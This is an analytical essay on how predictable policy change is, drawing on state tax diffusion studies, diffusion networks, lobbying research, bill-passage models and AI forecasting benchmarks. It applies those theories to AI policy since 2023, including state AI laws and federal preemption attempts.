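In an average year, 20 American states change at least one of six major taxes. With so many changes, some will follow a neighbour's by coincidence. Robinson and Tazhitdinova (2023), in *What Drives Tax Policy*, estimated how many would do so, using data from 1950 to 2020. For taxes on petrol and cigarettes, they counted bordering states as neighbours. For taxes on income, companies and sales, they counted a state's neighbours as the five states that received the most migrants from it.

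Depending on the tax, between 61% and 81% of changes came in the same year as a neighbour's change or the year after. To see how many of these matches chance would produce, Robinson and Tazhitdinova kept the number of changes the same, shuffled their dates at random 100 times, and counted the matches again. For personal and corporate income taxes, the shuffled dates matched about as often as the real ones, so the matches are not strong evidence of copying. Changes in sales, petrol and cigarette taxes followed neighbours' changes more often than chance would predict, perhaps because legislators expect shoppers to cross a border more readily than workers or companies.

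They then tried to predict tax changes from 166 variables covering the economy, party control, legislative rules, population, federal taxes and neighbours' taxes. Together, these variables explained less than 20% of the variation in the size and timing of changes. Predicting the level of a tax was easy, but only because this year's rate is usually close to last year's.

A model can also fit old data well by matching random quirks in it, so a fairer test uses data held back from fitting. Robinson (2023), in *Essays in Health and Public Economics*, a dissertation that includes the joint study as a chapter, reports such a test. The researchers fitted each model to a random 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 100 times. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained between 56% and 70% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but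 between −8% and 17% in the held-back data. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The best result from any method on held-back data was 19%, for increases in personal income tax.

Real forecasting would probably be harder still. Because the data were split at random, the models could learn from 2010 when predicting 2005. The researchers also deliberately included some variables that described the following year, such as whether the state would be in recession, to give the models the best chance of predicting well.

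A model that explains only a low percentage of the variation can still be useful. Suppose that 5% of states raise a certain tax each year, and a model correctly identifies a tenth of the states as having a 25% chance of raising it and the rest as having a chance of less than 3%. The model would clearly beat the base rate but explain only about 9% of the variation, because outcomes would still depend mostly on luck. Some of the predictions about whether a tax would rise or fall might therefore have practical value. The predictions of how much a tax would change had almost none, because no method explained more than 2% of the variation in the size of the change in the held-out data.

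Robinson and Tazhitdinova argue that tax policy should be easier to predict than this. If each of 100 legislators has a 70% chance of voting for a tax, a majority in favour is almost certain, even though each individual vote is uncertain. They conclude that either legislatures are more evenly split than they appear, researchers have missed an important influence such as lobbying, or the process involves a great deal of chance. The argument assumes that the unpredictable part of each legislator's vote is largely independent of the others. A deal between party leaders can move dozens of votes at once, which would make the total much less predictable.

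Taxes may also be a poor guide to other policies. Most of these changes adjusted a tax the state already had, while the Continuity Bill would be new to every province that adopted it. Robinson and Tazhitdinova also found changes over a decade somewhat easier to predict than changes from year to year. This suggests that some of the influences they measured do matter, but take effect at irregular times.

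### Working out who follows whom

Researchers can look for pairs of states in which one has repeatedly adopted policies soon after the other, without assuming in advance that borders or parties matter. Desmarais and colleagues did this with 187 policies. Their algorithm takes the order in which states adopted each policy and searches for a limited set of one-way links between states that could explain as many of these sequences as possible. If Oregon adopted many policies a year or two after California, and no other state's adoptions explained this better, the algorithm would draw a link from California to Oregon and count California as one of Oregon's "sources".

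The links for each year came only from adoptions in earlier years, as they would in a real forecast. The best-fitting version had 300 links, based on the previous 35 years of adoptions. Since 50 states can form 2,450 one-way pairs, about 12% of pairs had a link. Among bordering states the figure was between 10% and 20%, so sharing a border made a link only slightly more likely. New Jersey and Maryland, for example, modelled energy and emissions policies on California's, even though California is across the country.

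Desmarais and colleagues checked the network against newspaper stories that described one state's law as "modeled after" another's. States that appeared in more of these stories also tended to have more outgoing links, with a correlation of 0.70, or 0.50 on a scale that reduced the influence of New York and California. This is encouraging, but large states attract more coverage, which could make them stand out in both measures.

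They then added the sources to existing event history models. To test each model, they removed one observation, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted whether the state in the removed observation had adopted the policy that year. The percentages of correct predictions were as follows.

| Policy | Bordering states only | Inferred sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 94% | 96% | 95% |
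| Tribal gaming | 89% | 91% | 90% |
| Capital punishment | 75% | 78% | 78% |
| Restaurant smoking bans | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| 151 policies together | 93% | 93% | 94% |

These scores are high mainly because a state rarely adopts a given policy in any one year. Desmarais and colleagues turned each estimated chance into a random yes or no, so a state with a 4% chance received a "yes" 4% of the time. If every state had a 4% chance each year, random guesses based only on that average would be right about 92% of the time. A score of 93% may therefore reflect little knowledge of which states will act.

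The gains from adding the network are also small. The largest, for capital punishment, was three percentage points in 227 observations, or about seven more correct predictions. A different set of random draws could plausibly have changed the score by nearly as much. Other measures of fit support the network somewhat more. Across the 151 policies, a model with both sources and bordering states fitted best, but a model with only bordering states fitted better than one with only sources.

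A link also doesn't prove influence. Desmarais and colleagues ran a simulation in which states adopted policies only because of their own characteristics, and the algorithm still found links between them. Larger and richer states may face new problems earlier, or have more staff to draft laws, and so appear to lead states that would have acted anyway. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* introduces a newer method that infers the links within the event history model itself. This should make it easier to account for such characteristics, though only those that researchers have measured.

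### Choosing the first adopters

Diffusion networks appeal to advocates because they might show where to start. *The Seeds of Policy Change* (Boehmke, Rury, Desmarais and colleagues, 2017) examines how advocates can use diffusion to spread new policies and which states they should approach first.

The state that most often acts first is not always the one to choose. In the 2014 network, California was the first adopter of 24 policies, New York of 18 and Florida of only 13, but Florida had the most outgoing links from 1985 to 1994. Other states could not have copied seven of Florida's 13 policies from New York, or five of them from California, because those two states never adopted them.

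Two states with different followers may be a better pair to target than the two with the most followers. Suppose that ten states tend to follow state A. Nine tend to follow B, but eight of those also follow A. Only six follow C, but none of them follows A. Winning A and B would reach 11 states, while winning A and C would reach 16. As when choosing a venue, the organisation would also have to consider how much its own work would raise the chance of a law in each state.

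All of this assumes that follower states would also copy a law that an outside campaign brought about. The past links between states come mostly from laws that states passed for their own reasons. If Florida led because its population was ageing sooner than others', other states might not follow when a campaign persuades Florida to pass something unrelated to ageing. The evidence would be stronger if researchers studied laws that passed or failed by a few votes, where luck mattered a lot, and found that other states were more likely to copy the ones that passed.

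Advocates for the Continuity Bill also can't be sure that the network applies to AI laws. It comes from decades of adoptions across many subjects, and Desmarais and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of policy had followed different paths. Rules on AI may spread along the same paths, but state AI laws are too recent to have contributed to the 2014 network. Until there is better evidence, an organisation would be safer starting in a province where the law would be worth having even if nobody copied it.

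## How predictable is policy change by any method?

The advocacy coalition framework, punctuated equilibrium theory and diffusion models are poor at predicting whether a particular government will adopt a particular policy in a given year. The theories may be at fault, or such events may be hard to predict by any method. People have also tried to predict them with base rates, statistical models, expert judgment, forecasting tournaments and, more recently, AI. Some of these methods beat the base rate, though usually by less than an advocate would hope.

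### What a forecast has to beat

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, studied 68,863 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015. About 4% became law, so always predicting "no" would be right about 96% of the time, and high accuracy doesn't demonstrate skill. Accuracy also doesn't reflect whether a forecaster was 51% or 99% sure.

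The Brier score works with probabilities instead. For each bill, let p be the forecast chance that it passes, and let o be 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If 4% of bills pass and a forecaster gives every bill a 4% chance, the score is

0.04 × (0.04 − 1)² + 0.96 × (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0384

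For bills like these, 0.0384 is the figure that a theory must beat. Saying 0% every time scores 0.04, which is slightly worse.

Suppose an analyst uses a theory to pick out 100 promising bills from 1,000. Twenty of them pass, as do 20 of the other 900, so the chosen bills pass at five times the overall rate of 4%. If the analyst gives each chosen bill a 20% chance and each of the others 2.2%, the Brier score (lower is better) is 0.0356, about 7% better than giving every bill a 4% chance. Accuracy doesn't improve, because "no" is still the best guess for every bill. If the analyst is overconfident and gives the chosen bills a 60% chance, the score is 0.0516, far worse than using the base rate. Scholars who use ACF or PET rarely attach probabilities to their expectations, so whoever turns those expectations into a forecast has to supply the numbers and can easily turn a good ranking into a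 poor forecast.

### How often do the usual explanations work?

Beating the base rate requires knowing what affects policy and by how much. *The Determinants of Public Policy* (Burstein, 2020) brought together research on public opinion, interest groups, the party balance and other supposed influences. More often than not, a variable that scholars expected to influence policy had no effect. When one did have an effect, the researchers very seldom reported its size.

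A forecaster can't do much with the finding without knowing the size of the effect. Knowing that opposition from a finance ministry makes a bill less likely to pass doesn't help much if the chance might fall from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1%. Desmarais and colleagues estimated that bordering states have a small effect, but a forecaster can use that estimate. Burstein also found that variables had more impact when policymakers could learn more from them about what the public wants, and that researchers paid little attention to the variables most likely to matter.

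Another review, Burstein's *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2020), looks at how 19 theories about the impact of advocacy performed in tests published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. Their predictions fitted the data just over half the time. If "fitted" means a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, that may be better than it sounds, because chance alone would produce such a result in only a few per cent of tests. However, most of these theories predict only that advocacy will affect policy, not who will win.

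Measurement may explain some of the failures. *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail to Affect Policy?* (2020) lists it among the likely reasons, along with the small amount of advocacy on many issues. In *Lobbying Influence*, Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021) surveyed 312 participants in Swiss energy policy and compared three measures of influence: how far each participant got what it wanted, how influential it thought it was, and how influential others thought it was. Money predicted all three measures, but more money went with more influence on only some of them.

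Earlier statistical studies of policy also had weak results. Blomquist (2015), in *Policy Theories Relying on Socioeconomic Characteristics*, traces this research back to 1963, when Richard Dawson and James Robinson compared welfare policies in 46 American states. Income, industry and urbanisation correlated with those policies much more closely than party competition did, and many similar studies followed. In 1980 Daniel Mazmanian and Paul Sabatier, who later helped create ACF, pointed out that such studies had explained only a fairly small share of the differences in policy. Robinson and Tazhitdinova got a similar result for state taxes four decades later.

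### Ninety-eight lobbying issues

Research on lobbying tends to concentrate on famous fights, which are not typical. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) wanted a random sample of the issues Washington lobbyists worked on. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to the fees for clinical social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They identified 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for four years. The sample therefore includes many issues on which nothing happened, unlike most ACF case studies.

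Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Of the 40 issues where it had changed by then, 27 saw significant change and 13 modest change, which fits PET's expectation that middling changes are uncommon. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) published a reply suggesting that a longer study might have found change on more than half the issues. That is possible, and it is a reason to distrust any base rate given without a time period.

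Resources were a poor guide to which side would win. On issues where the sides could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. Across eight kinds of resource, including members and allies in government, the side with more of the resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, and none of the results differed significantly from chance. According to the synopsis of the finished *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), resources account for under 5% of the variation in success.

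One reason is that rich and poor organisations often join the same side, and so win or lose together. Another is that a wealthy side tends to attract wealthy opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance. The side seeking change had the advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on five of those 12, or 42%. Policy changed on 40% of all the issues with organised interests on more than one side, so the advantage seems to have made little difference, although Baumgartner and colleagues thought the result suggested that a large advantage may help. Money looked more useful for defending existing policy, which survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders had far more. But this could be luck, because if policy normally survives 60% of the time, it would survive on at least six issues out of seven about one time in six.

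Wealth may still matter. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that existing policy already reflects what the wealthy won in earlier rounds. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts their results with those of Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied more than 2,000 policy questions. Gilens and Page found that the positions of the top interest groups and industries predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did. Both findings could be right, because Gilens and Page looked at what the most powerful groups wanted, while Baumgartner and colleagues looked at which side of a particular fight had more money.

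The presidential administration's position was a much better guide than money. The table below uses Baumgartner and colleagues' counts for significant change. The "neither" row is the remainder, assuming that the administration never took both sides of an issue.

| The administration was | Issues | Significant change within two years | Within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing for change | 12 | 7 (58%) | 8 (67%) |
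| Defending existing policy | 18 | 1 (6%) | 3 (17%) |
| Doing neither | 68 | 9 (13%) | 16 (24%) |
| All issues | 98 | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

A forecaster who gave each issue the two-year rate in its row would have a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.143 for one who gave every issue the overall rate, an improvement of about a sixth from a single fact. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the rates were calculated from the same 98 issues used to test them. Presidents may also prefer fights they expect to win, so their support may partly reflect a policy's chances rather than improve them. That matters to an advocate who plans to spend a year trying to win the administration over, though not to a forecaster.

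The evidence on attention, which PET's proponents emphasize, is less clear. Significant change came within four years on 14 of the 34 issues that attracted high or very high attention (41%) and on 13 of the other 64 (20%), but grouping the issues this way after seeing the results exaggerates the difference. Baumgartner and colleagues used four levels of attention and found no statistically significant relationship with policy change. They also note that journalists and officials may pay attention to an issue because they already expect change.

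### Predicting which bills pass

Bills are convenient for statistical models because there are thousands of them and each one clearly passes or fails. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses, used it to predict every bill in the next one, and repeated this seven times. Unlike the models in the state tax study, this one was trained only on data from before the period it predicted. It used each bill's text and context, such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee positions. The base rate was the share of bills from the same chamber that had passed in earlier Congresses.

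| Information used | Brier score | Improvement over base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.035 | |
| Text at introduction | 0.035 | none |
| Context at introduction | 0.031 | 11% |
| Text and context at introduction | 0.029 | 17% |
| Text and context, latest version | 0.021 | 40% |

When a member introduces a bill, a forecaster can learn more from who sponsored it than from its text. A bill had a much better chance if the sponsor's party held the majority in the chamber, and a somewhat better chance if the sponsor had served many terms.

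The large improvement from using the latest version of a bill's text partly reflects progress the bill has already made. The text of 87% of bills never changes after introduction, because they get no further, so a bill with new text has usually advanced already.

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, is an example. The model estimated its chance of passing at 23% at introduction and 60% from the latest text, against a base rate of 5%. But at introduction the bill was a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces, and legislators later replaced its contents with 906 pages on health care. A good forecast for the bill with that number would have given a health campaigner no information about health reform in particular. Conversely, the Continuity Bill could die while its clauses became law inside another bill.

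Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle (2018), in *How Predictable is Your State?*, modelled more than a million state bills to predict whether each would get out of committee and reach the floor of its chamber, a step before enactment. On average 41% did, but the rate was under 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Always guessing the more common outcome in each state was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% using only titles and short descriptions, 76% using only sponsors, and 86% using everything known at introduction. Adding later steps, such as amendments and committee votes, raised it to 94%.

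The important features also differed between states. Whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party was the most important sponsor feature in Wisconsin, where parties are strong, and among the least important in Texas, where they are weaker. A national model could easily hide this difference.

AI bills are harder to model because so few have passed. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) counted 558 AI-related bills in the US Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) have become law, although the current Congress is still sitting. The paper also tested how well language models could predict whether governments in many places would adopt AI measures. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of adopted measures predicted correctly and the percentage of failed measures predicted correctly, so always predicting failure scores only 0.50. A model given only the text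 of the measure scored 0.80, and adding the events that led up to the measure raised this to 0.89. But a rule that used only which government was considering the measure scored 0.86, apparently because most of the measures collected from some places had passed and most of those from others had failed.

### Human and AI forecasters

Experts can draw on information that no dataset contains, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In 2001 a Cuban-American lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that Fidel Castro was "on his last legs" and that Cuban politics would probably change dramatically within a year, but Castro was still in charge five years later.

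The psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyzed about two decades of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group, they did worse than simple rules that extrapolated past trends. Experts who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas and were readier to doubt themselves. This is a reason to be wary of forecasting from ACF alone or PET alone. Later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging, because a small number of "superforecasters" consistently did better than other people.

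AI systems have now roughly caught up with skilled human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on ForecastBench. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought the best language models couldn't compete.

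Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a gap that could easily be luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Choosing the right bots also matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

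These headline results combine all kinds of questions, and there is less evidence on politics alone. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On questions that closed after June 2025, forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of about 0.216, while four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. That is 11% to 15% better than the base rate, close to what Nay achieved for newly introduced bills. On the political questions, the Claude models scored between 0.165 and 0.219, so politics was neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than other subjects. But there were at most 64 political questions, and the models were given only the question, without any news. Systems that can search for information should do better, and newer models are now available.

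*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that every model it covered did better on politics and governance than on economics and finance. But a "politics" category can include elections and appointments as well as legislation, so neither study isolates policy change.

Tournament questions also have to close soon enough for someone to score them, and lobbying often takes longer. On 62 of the 98 issues in the lobbying study, it began before the two-year period the researchers first studied and continued after it. A good record on questions that close this summer is encouraging but weak evidence about whether a country will limit its ministries' dependence on AI by 2032.

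Even so, asking an AI forecaster about the Continuity Bill takes little effort, and the answer is likely to be better than a campaigner's own guess. But the organisation couldn't tell from a single number how much difference its own work would make.

### Can a theory pick the right comparison?

To give a policy process theory a Brier score, someone would have to derive probabilities from it for many bills before the votes. The main tests of the three theories used outcomes that were already known, and the Swiss energy forecast by Markard and colleagues included no probability. Le and colleagues have recorded 68 predictions that they intend to score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. But those predictions come from language models working with public records, not from ACF, PET or diffusion research.

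A defender of the theories might reply that they are not meant to produce the probability. They could still help a forecaster choose which cases to count as comparable, and every base rate depends on that choice. Suppose the Continuity Bill were before the US Congress. Its chance of passing would be about 4% based on all bills, and 2.5% based on AI bills. Based on lobbying issues where the administration was pushing for change, the chance of significant change within two years would be 58%. The last figure is not strictly comparable, since an issue can succeed through any of several bills or through a regulation. But the range is so wide that the choice of comparison probably matters more than any later adjustment.

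This reply has some merit. The table of administration positions sorts issues by who holds power, much as an ACF scholar interested in veto players would, and this clearly helps. Le and colleagues also got better results when they added earlier events, as one would expect if shocks and shifts of attention matter.

Forecasters can find good comparisons without a theory. Nay, like Eidelman and colleagues, started with features that earlier researchers had proposed and used data to find out which mattered. Theory also doesn't always show which comparison to use. Diffusion researchers had reasons to expect states to follow either their neighbours or states run by the same party, and DellaVigna and Kim had to use data to show that party had become the better guide since 2000. Someone who knows several theories can also find one to justify almost any comparison, including the one that gives the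 answer they want.

A comparison that is useful for forecasting can also mislead someone deciding what to do. In Nay's data, 4.3% of House bills became law, compared with 2.5% of Senate bills. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a bill should use those rates, but they don't show that an advocate would do better to start in the House. Once the model accounted for other differences between the bills, those that started in the House had a slightly lower estimated chance of becoming law. Nay warns that even this adjusted estimate doesn't measure cause and effect.

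The argument for using theory is strongest where there are few past cases. Fourteen AI laws are too few to train a statistical model to distinguish AI bills that pass from those that don't, so an analyst has to use bills on other subjects, such as data protection or nuclear safety. A theory can give the analyst a reason to choose one subject over another. The analyst should record that choice before looking up how often bills on each subject passed.

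## How well do the theories fit AI policy since 2023?

AI policy now has enough history of its own to test the theories on. Researchers have applied all three to it, mostly to explain decisions governments had already made. Three episodes allow a further test: the spread of American state AI laws and the federal attempts to override them, the European Union's AI Act, and governments' response to the AI break-ins and cyberattacks of 2026.

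### Coalitions that have not settled

ACF forecasts that coalitions stay stable for about a decade, but applying that forecast requires knowing who is on each side, and in AI policy the sides have been slow to form. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) invited 7,355 American state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices responded. They also studied four debates over AI rules that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had enacted. They found broad support in both parties and attributed it to the novelty of the issue, which had no settled coalitions, party positions or obvious institutional home.

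This led to some unusual alliances. In Idaho, the cash bail industry favoured regulating software that assesses defendants before trial, because the software threatened its business. In Colorado, supporters of limits on facial recognition presented the technology as an issue for schools as well as the police, which helped them avoid a familiar partisan fight. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", in which advocates choose which established policy topic to attach a new issue to. They thought opportunities to do this were already shrinking, because lobbyists had become better coordinated and AI had become tied to topics on which the parties disagree. But they studied only rules that passed, so they could not observe how often partisan conflict had stopped a bill.

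The organisations that tried to influence the EU's AI Act do not divide neatly either. In a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) analysed submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Lake coded the sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9% of the average submission, and used an algorithm to sort the organisations into six groups by the beliefs they emphasised. Companies and business associations made up about 70% of the group most concerned with workable compliance, and NGOs were the largest part of the group most concerned with rights. The biggest group, which cared mainly about standards, certification and risk assessment, had members from every sector.

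Lake then compared each group's beliefs with the Commission's 2020 white paper and the 2024 law. From the white paper to the law, the resemblance fell least for the technical group and most for the groups that emphasised innovation and industry's concerns. The method measures which topics a text emphasises, so it barely distinguishes a strict rule on audits from a weak one, and any law has to include more about procedures than a white paper does. The larger fall therefore doesn't mean that industry lost. Lake acknowledges that the analysis can't explain why particular beliefs prevailed. The groups are also not coalitions in ACF's full sense, because their members may never have coordinated.

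Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, who also used EU consultation data, found a more familiar division between businesses and other organisations. Businesses were less worried about AI's harms and keener on light regulation. Both results can be true, because businesses may differ from charities on average even if many individual organisations don't fit the pattern.

Müller-Perron's *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* describes two coalitions during the Biden administration: "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. The paper uses their beliefs, resources and strategies to explain why the country had adopted so few binding rules, an outcome that was already known. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) similarly uses Chinese news coverage from 2013 onwards to explain how companies and civic groups shaped China's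 part in global AI governance.

By 2026, the membership of the American coalitions on AI had changed. In March, as Axios reported in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), conservative groups and child safety advocates formed the Alliance for a Better Future, with money and polling ready to campaign for stricter AI rules. Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, told The Daily Signal that the dispute over AI on the American right was "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". An ACF scholar could place these conservatives in the stricter coalition, because coalitions form around beliefs rather than parties. But an advocate relying on a list of allies from the Biden years would probably have overlooked them.

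### How AI's image changed twice

Research on attention and policy images, two of PET's main concepts, has also described changes after they happened. Cheung's *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025) found that Britain changed its approach to governing AI after new models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to talk of a threat to humanity. In Sweden, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, studied newspaper opinion pieces from before and after the release of ChatGPT. They expected the debate to have become more concerned with risk, and their preliminary findings suggest that academics, rather than politicians, were leading it. Interest among opinion writers is therefore a doubtful guide to what a parliament will do.

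The American image of AI changed again soon afterwards. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how existential risk was central to the government's discussion of AI in 2023, before officials began to treat regulation as an obstacle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called regulation "essential" at a congressional hearing, but fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision.

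Congressional hearings on AI brought in fewer outsiders than PET's account of nuclear power would suggest. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed the hearings that a Senate subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A PET scholar could say that industry kept its monopoly because too few newcomers took part, but could also have cited the same hearings as the start of the monopoly's decline if Congress had passed a strict law in 2024.

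### What a model of state AI laws shows

Diffusion research on AI has produced the most precise results. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) fitted event history models to state AI laws. States had enacted 27 (15%) of the 181 AI bills introduced between 2018 and August 2022.

States were not reliably more likely to pass an AI law when a bordering state or an ideologically similar one had done so, but they may still influence one another on AI. In the main model, a bordering adopter multiplied a state's odds of adoption by about 2.4, with a 95% range from about 0.4 to 15. That range includes both a large negative effect and a very large positive one. It also includes 1.25, Desmarais and colleagues' estimate for state policies in general. With 27 laws and 15 explanatory variables, the model had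 little chance of detecting an effect that small.

Unemployment and inflation seemed to matter more. One extra percentage point of inflation reduced the odds of adoption by about 92% in the main model. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI policy when voters are anxious about the economy. But they used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the estimate depends on comparing only about six years. Almost anything else that differed between those years could have produced the result.

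The models also contain a strong upward trend. In the version that allows a state to adopt more than one law, each passing year multiplied the odds by about 5.4. If a state had a 5% chance of passing an AI law in 2022 and nothing else changed, its chance would be 22% in 2023, 61% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. Someone who extended this trend would have expected nearly every state to be passing AI laws by now, and would have been roughly right about the direction. But the trend doesn't explain how laws spread between states, and extending it wouldn't have predicted what the laws would contain.

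Earlier votes were a sign of how the politics would change. Across 32 final votes on AI bills between 2019 and 2022, party unity started low but rose faster than on other subjects, and by 2022 it was above the average for all votes. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to support AI bills that protected consumers.

Later studies cover more bills. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* examines bills introduced in the states between January 2023 and October 2025, and its *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* looks at which bills pass, using variables such as income, poverty and workforce skills. These traits change slowly, so they are better for predicting where laws will pass than when. Even for predicting where, a plausible trait may not help. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* emphasises the professionalism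 of legislatures, including their staff and session length, but Parinandi and colleagues found no reliable effect of professionalism.

Comparing the texts of bills may reveal more about influence than comparing their dates. Two legislatures could act in the same year by coincidence, but they are unlikely to write the same unusual paragraph independently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes research on how AI bills in Congress copied language from one another between 2023 and April 2025. Copying doesn't show that the later bill would have failed without the earlier one, and both texts may come from the same lobbyist.

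### State laws and the attempts to override them

Anyone who tests the theories in December 2026 already knows most of the AI policy outcomes, and can easily remember only the parts of each theory that fit them. One safeguard is to ask what a careful reader of the theory would have expected beforehand, and whether the theory would have fitted the opposite outcome just as well.

The American states provide the most cases. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), legislators introduced 86 bills on private companies' use of AI in 2023 and 589 in 2025. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that by 1 July, more than half of the states had together enacted over 100 AI laws in their current sessions.

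The number of bills looks like one of the bursts that PET's proponents expect, but their content looks less like one. CSMaP's *State Technology Policy Report 2025* found that 48 states passed 345 technology laws that year, 45% more than in 2024, but that they favoured narrow laws over broad ones. Whether this is a punctuation depends on whether the analyst looks at the number of laws or their significance. If the states had passed only a few laws, a PET scholar could have explained that as the result of friction.

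The best-known state bills concern the most capable models. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue those that did not. The bill divided AI researchers, companies and policymakers (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

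An analyst using Heinmiller's version of ACF would have identified Newsom as a veto player before he decided on either bill. That was correct but not very informative, because nobody could be sure which side he would take. His message vetoing SB 1047 should have made his decision on SB 53 easier to forecast. In it he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. An analyst who took this as his core belief would have expected him to veto SB 53, which also applies to developers of the largest models, but he signed it. An analyst who thought he mainly objected to the burden on companies would have made a better forecast. ACF offers no way to choose between these readings before Newsom signed.

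Adoption dates can mislead, as New York's RAISE Act shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed California's SB 53, so a diffusion dataset would show New York following California. But New York's legislature passed its bill in June, three months before California's passed SB 53. The law's text is clearer evidence of influence, because Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. The states don't share a border, but Democrats control both, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that party has become a better predictor of policy diffusion than geography. A veto in New York wouldn't have contradicted that finding, because diffusion models give any one state only a modest chance of adopting a policy in a given year.

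Adoption is also not always final. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and has since repealed and replaced it, according to a legal briefing that *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites. A database that records only the year of adoption would still list Colorado as an early adopter of the original policy.

Meanwhile, federal politicians have tried several times to stop or limit such laws. A federal law that overrides a state law "preempts" it.

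| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | President Trump signed it, but an order can't repeal state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a single national standard | Proposal to Congress |
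| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Many House Democrats rejected it |
| September 2026 | Senate draft that would override state laws | Still under negotiation in mid-September |

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) traces the attempts to set a national standard up to March. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that by then two legislative attempts had failed, and the White House was still citing Colorado's and New York's laws as reasons for one.

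The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required audits of leading AI companies twice a year, and that some House Democrats opposed it within hours.

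An analyst estimating the chance of preemption in early 2025 would have had to choose between the base rate for AI bills in Congress (2.5%) and the rate for changes the administration was pushing for (58%), since preemption was both. The lower rate has been the better predictor so far.

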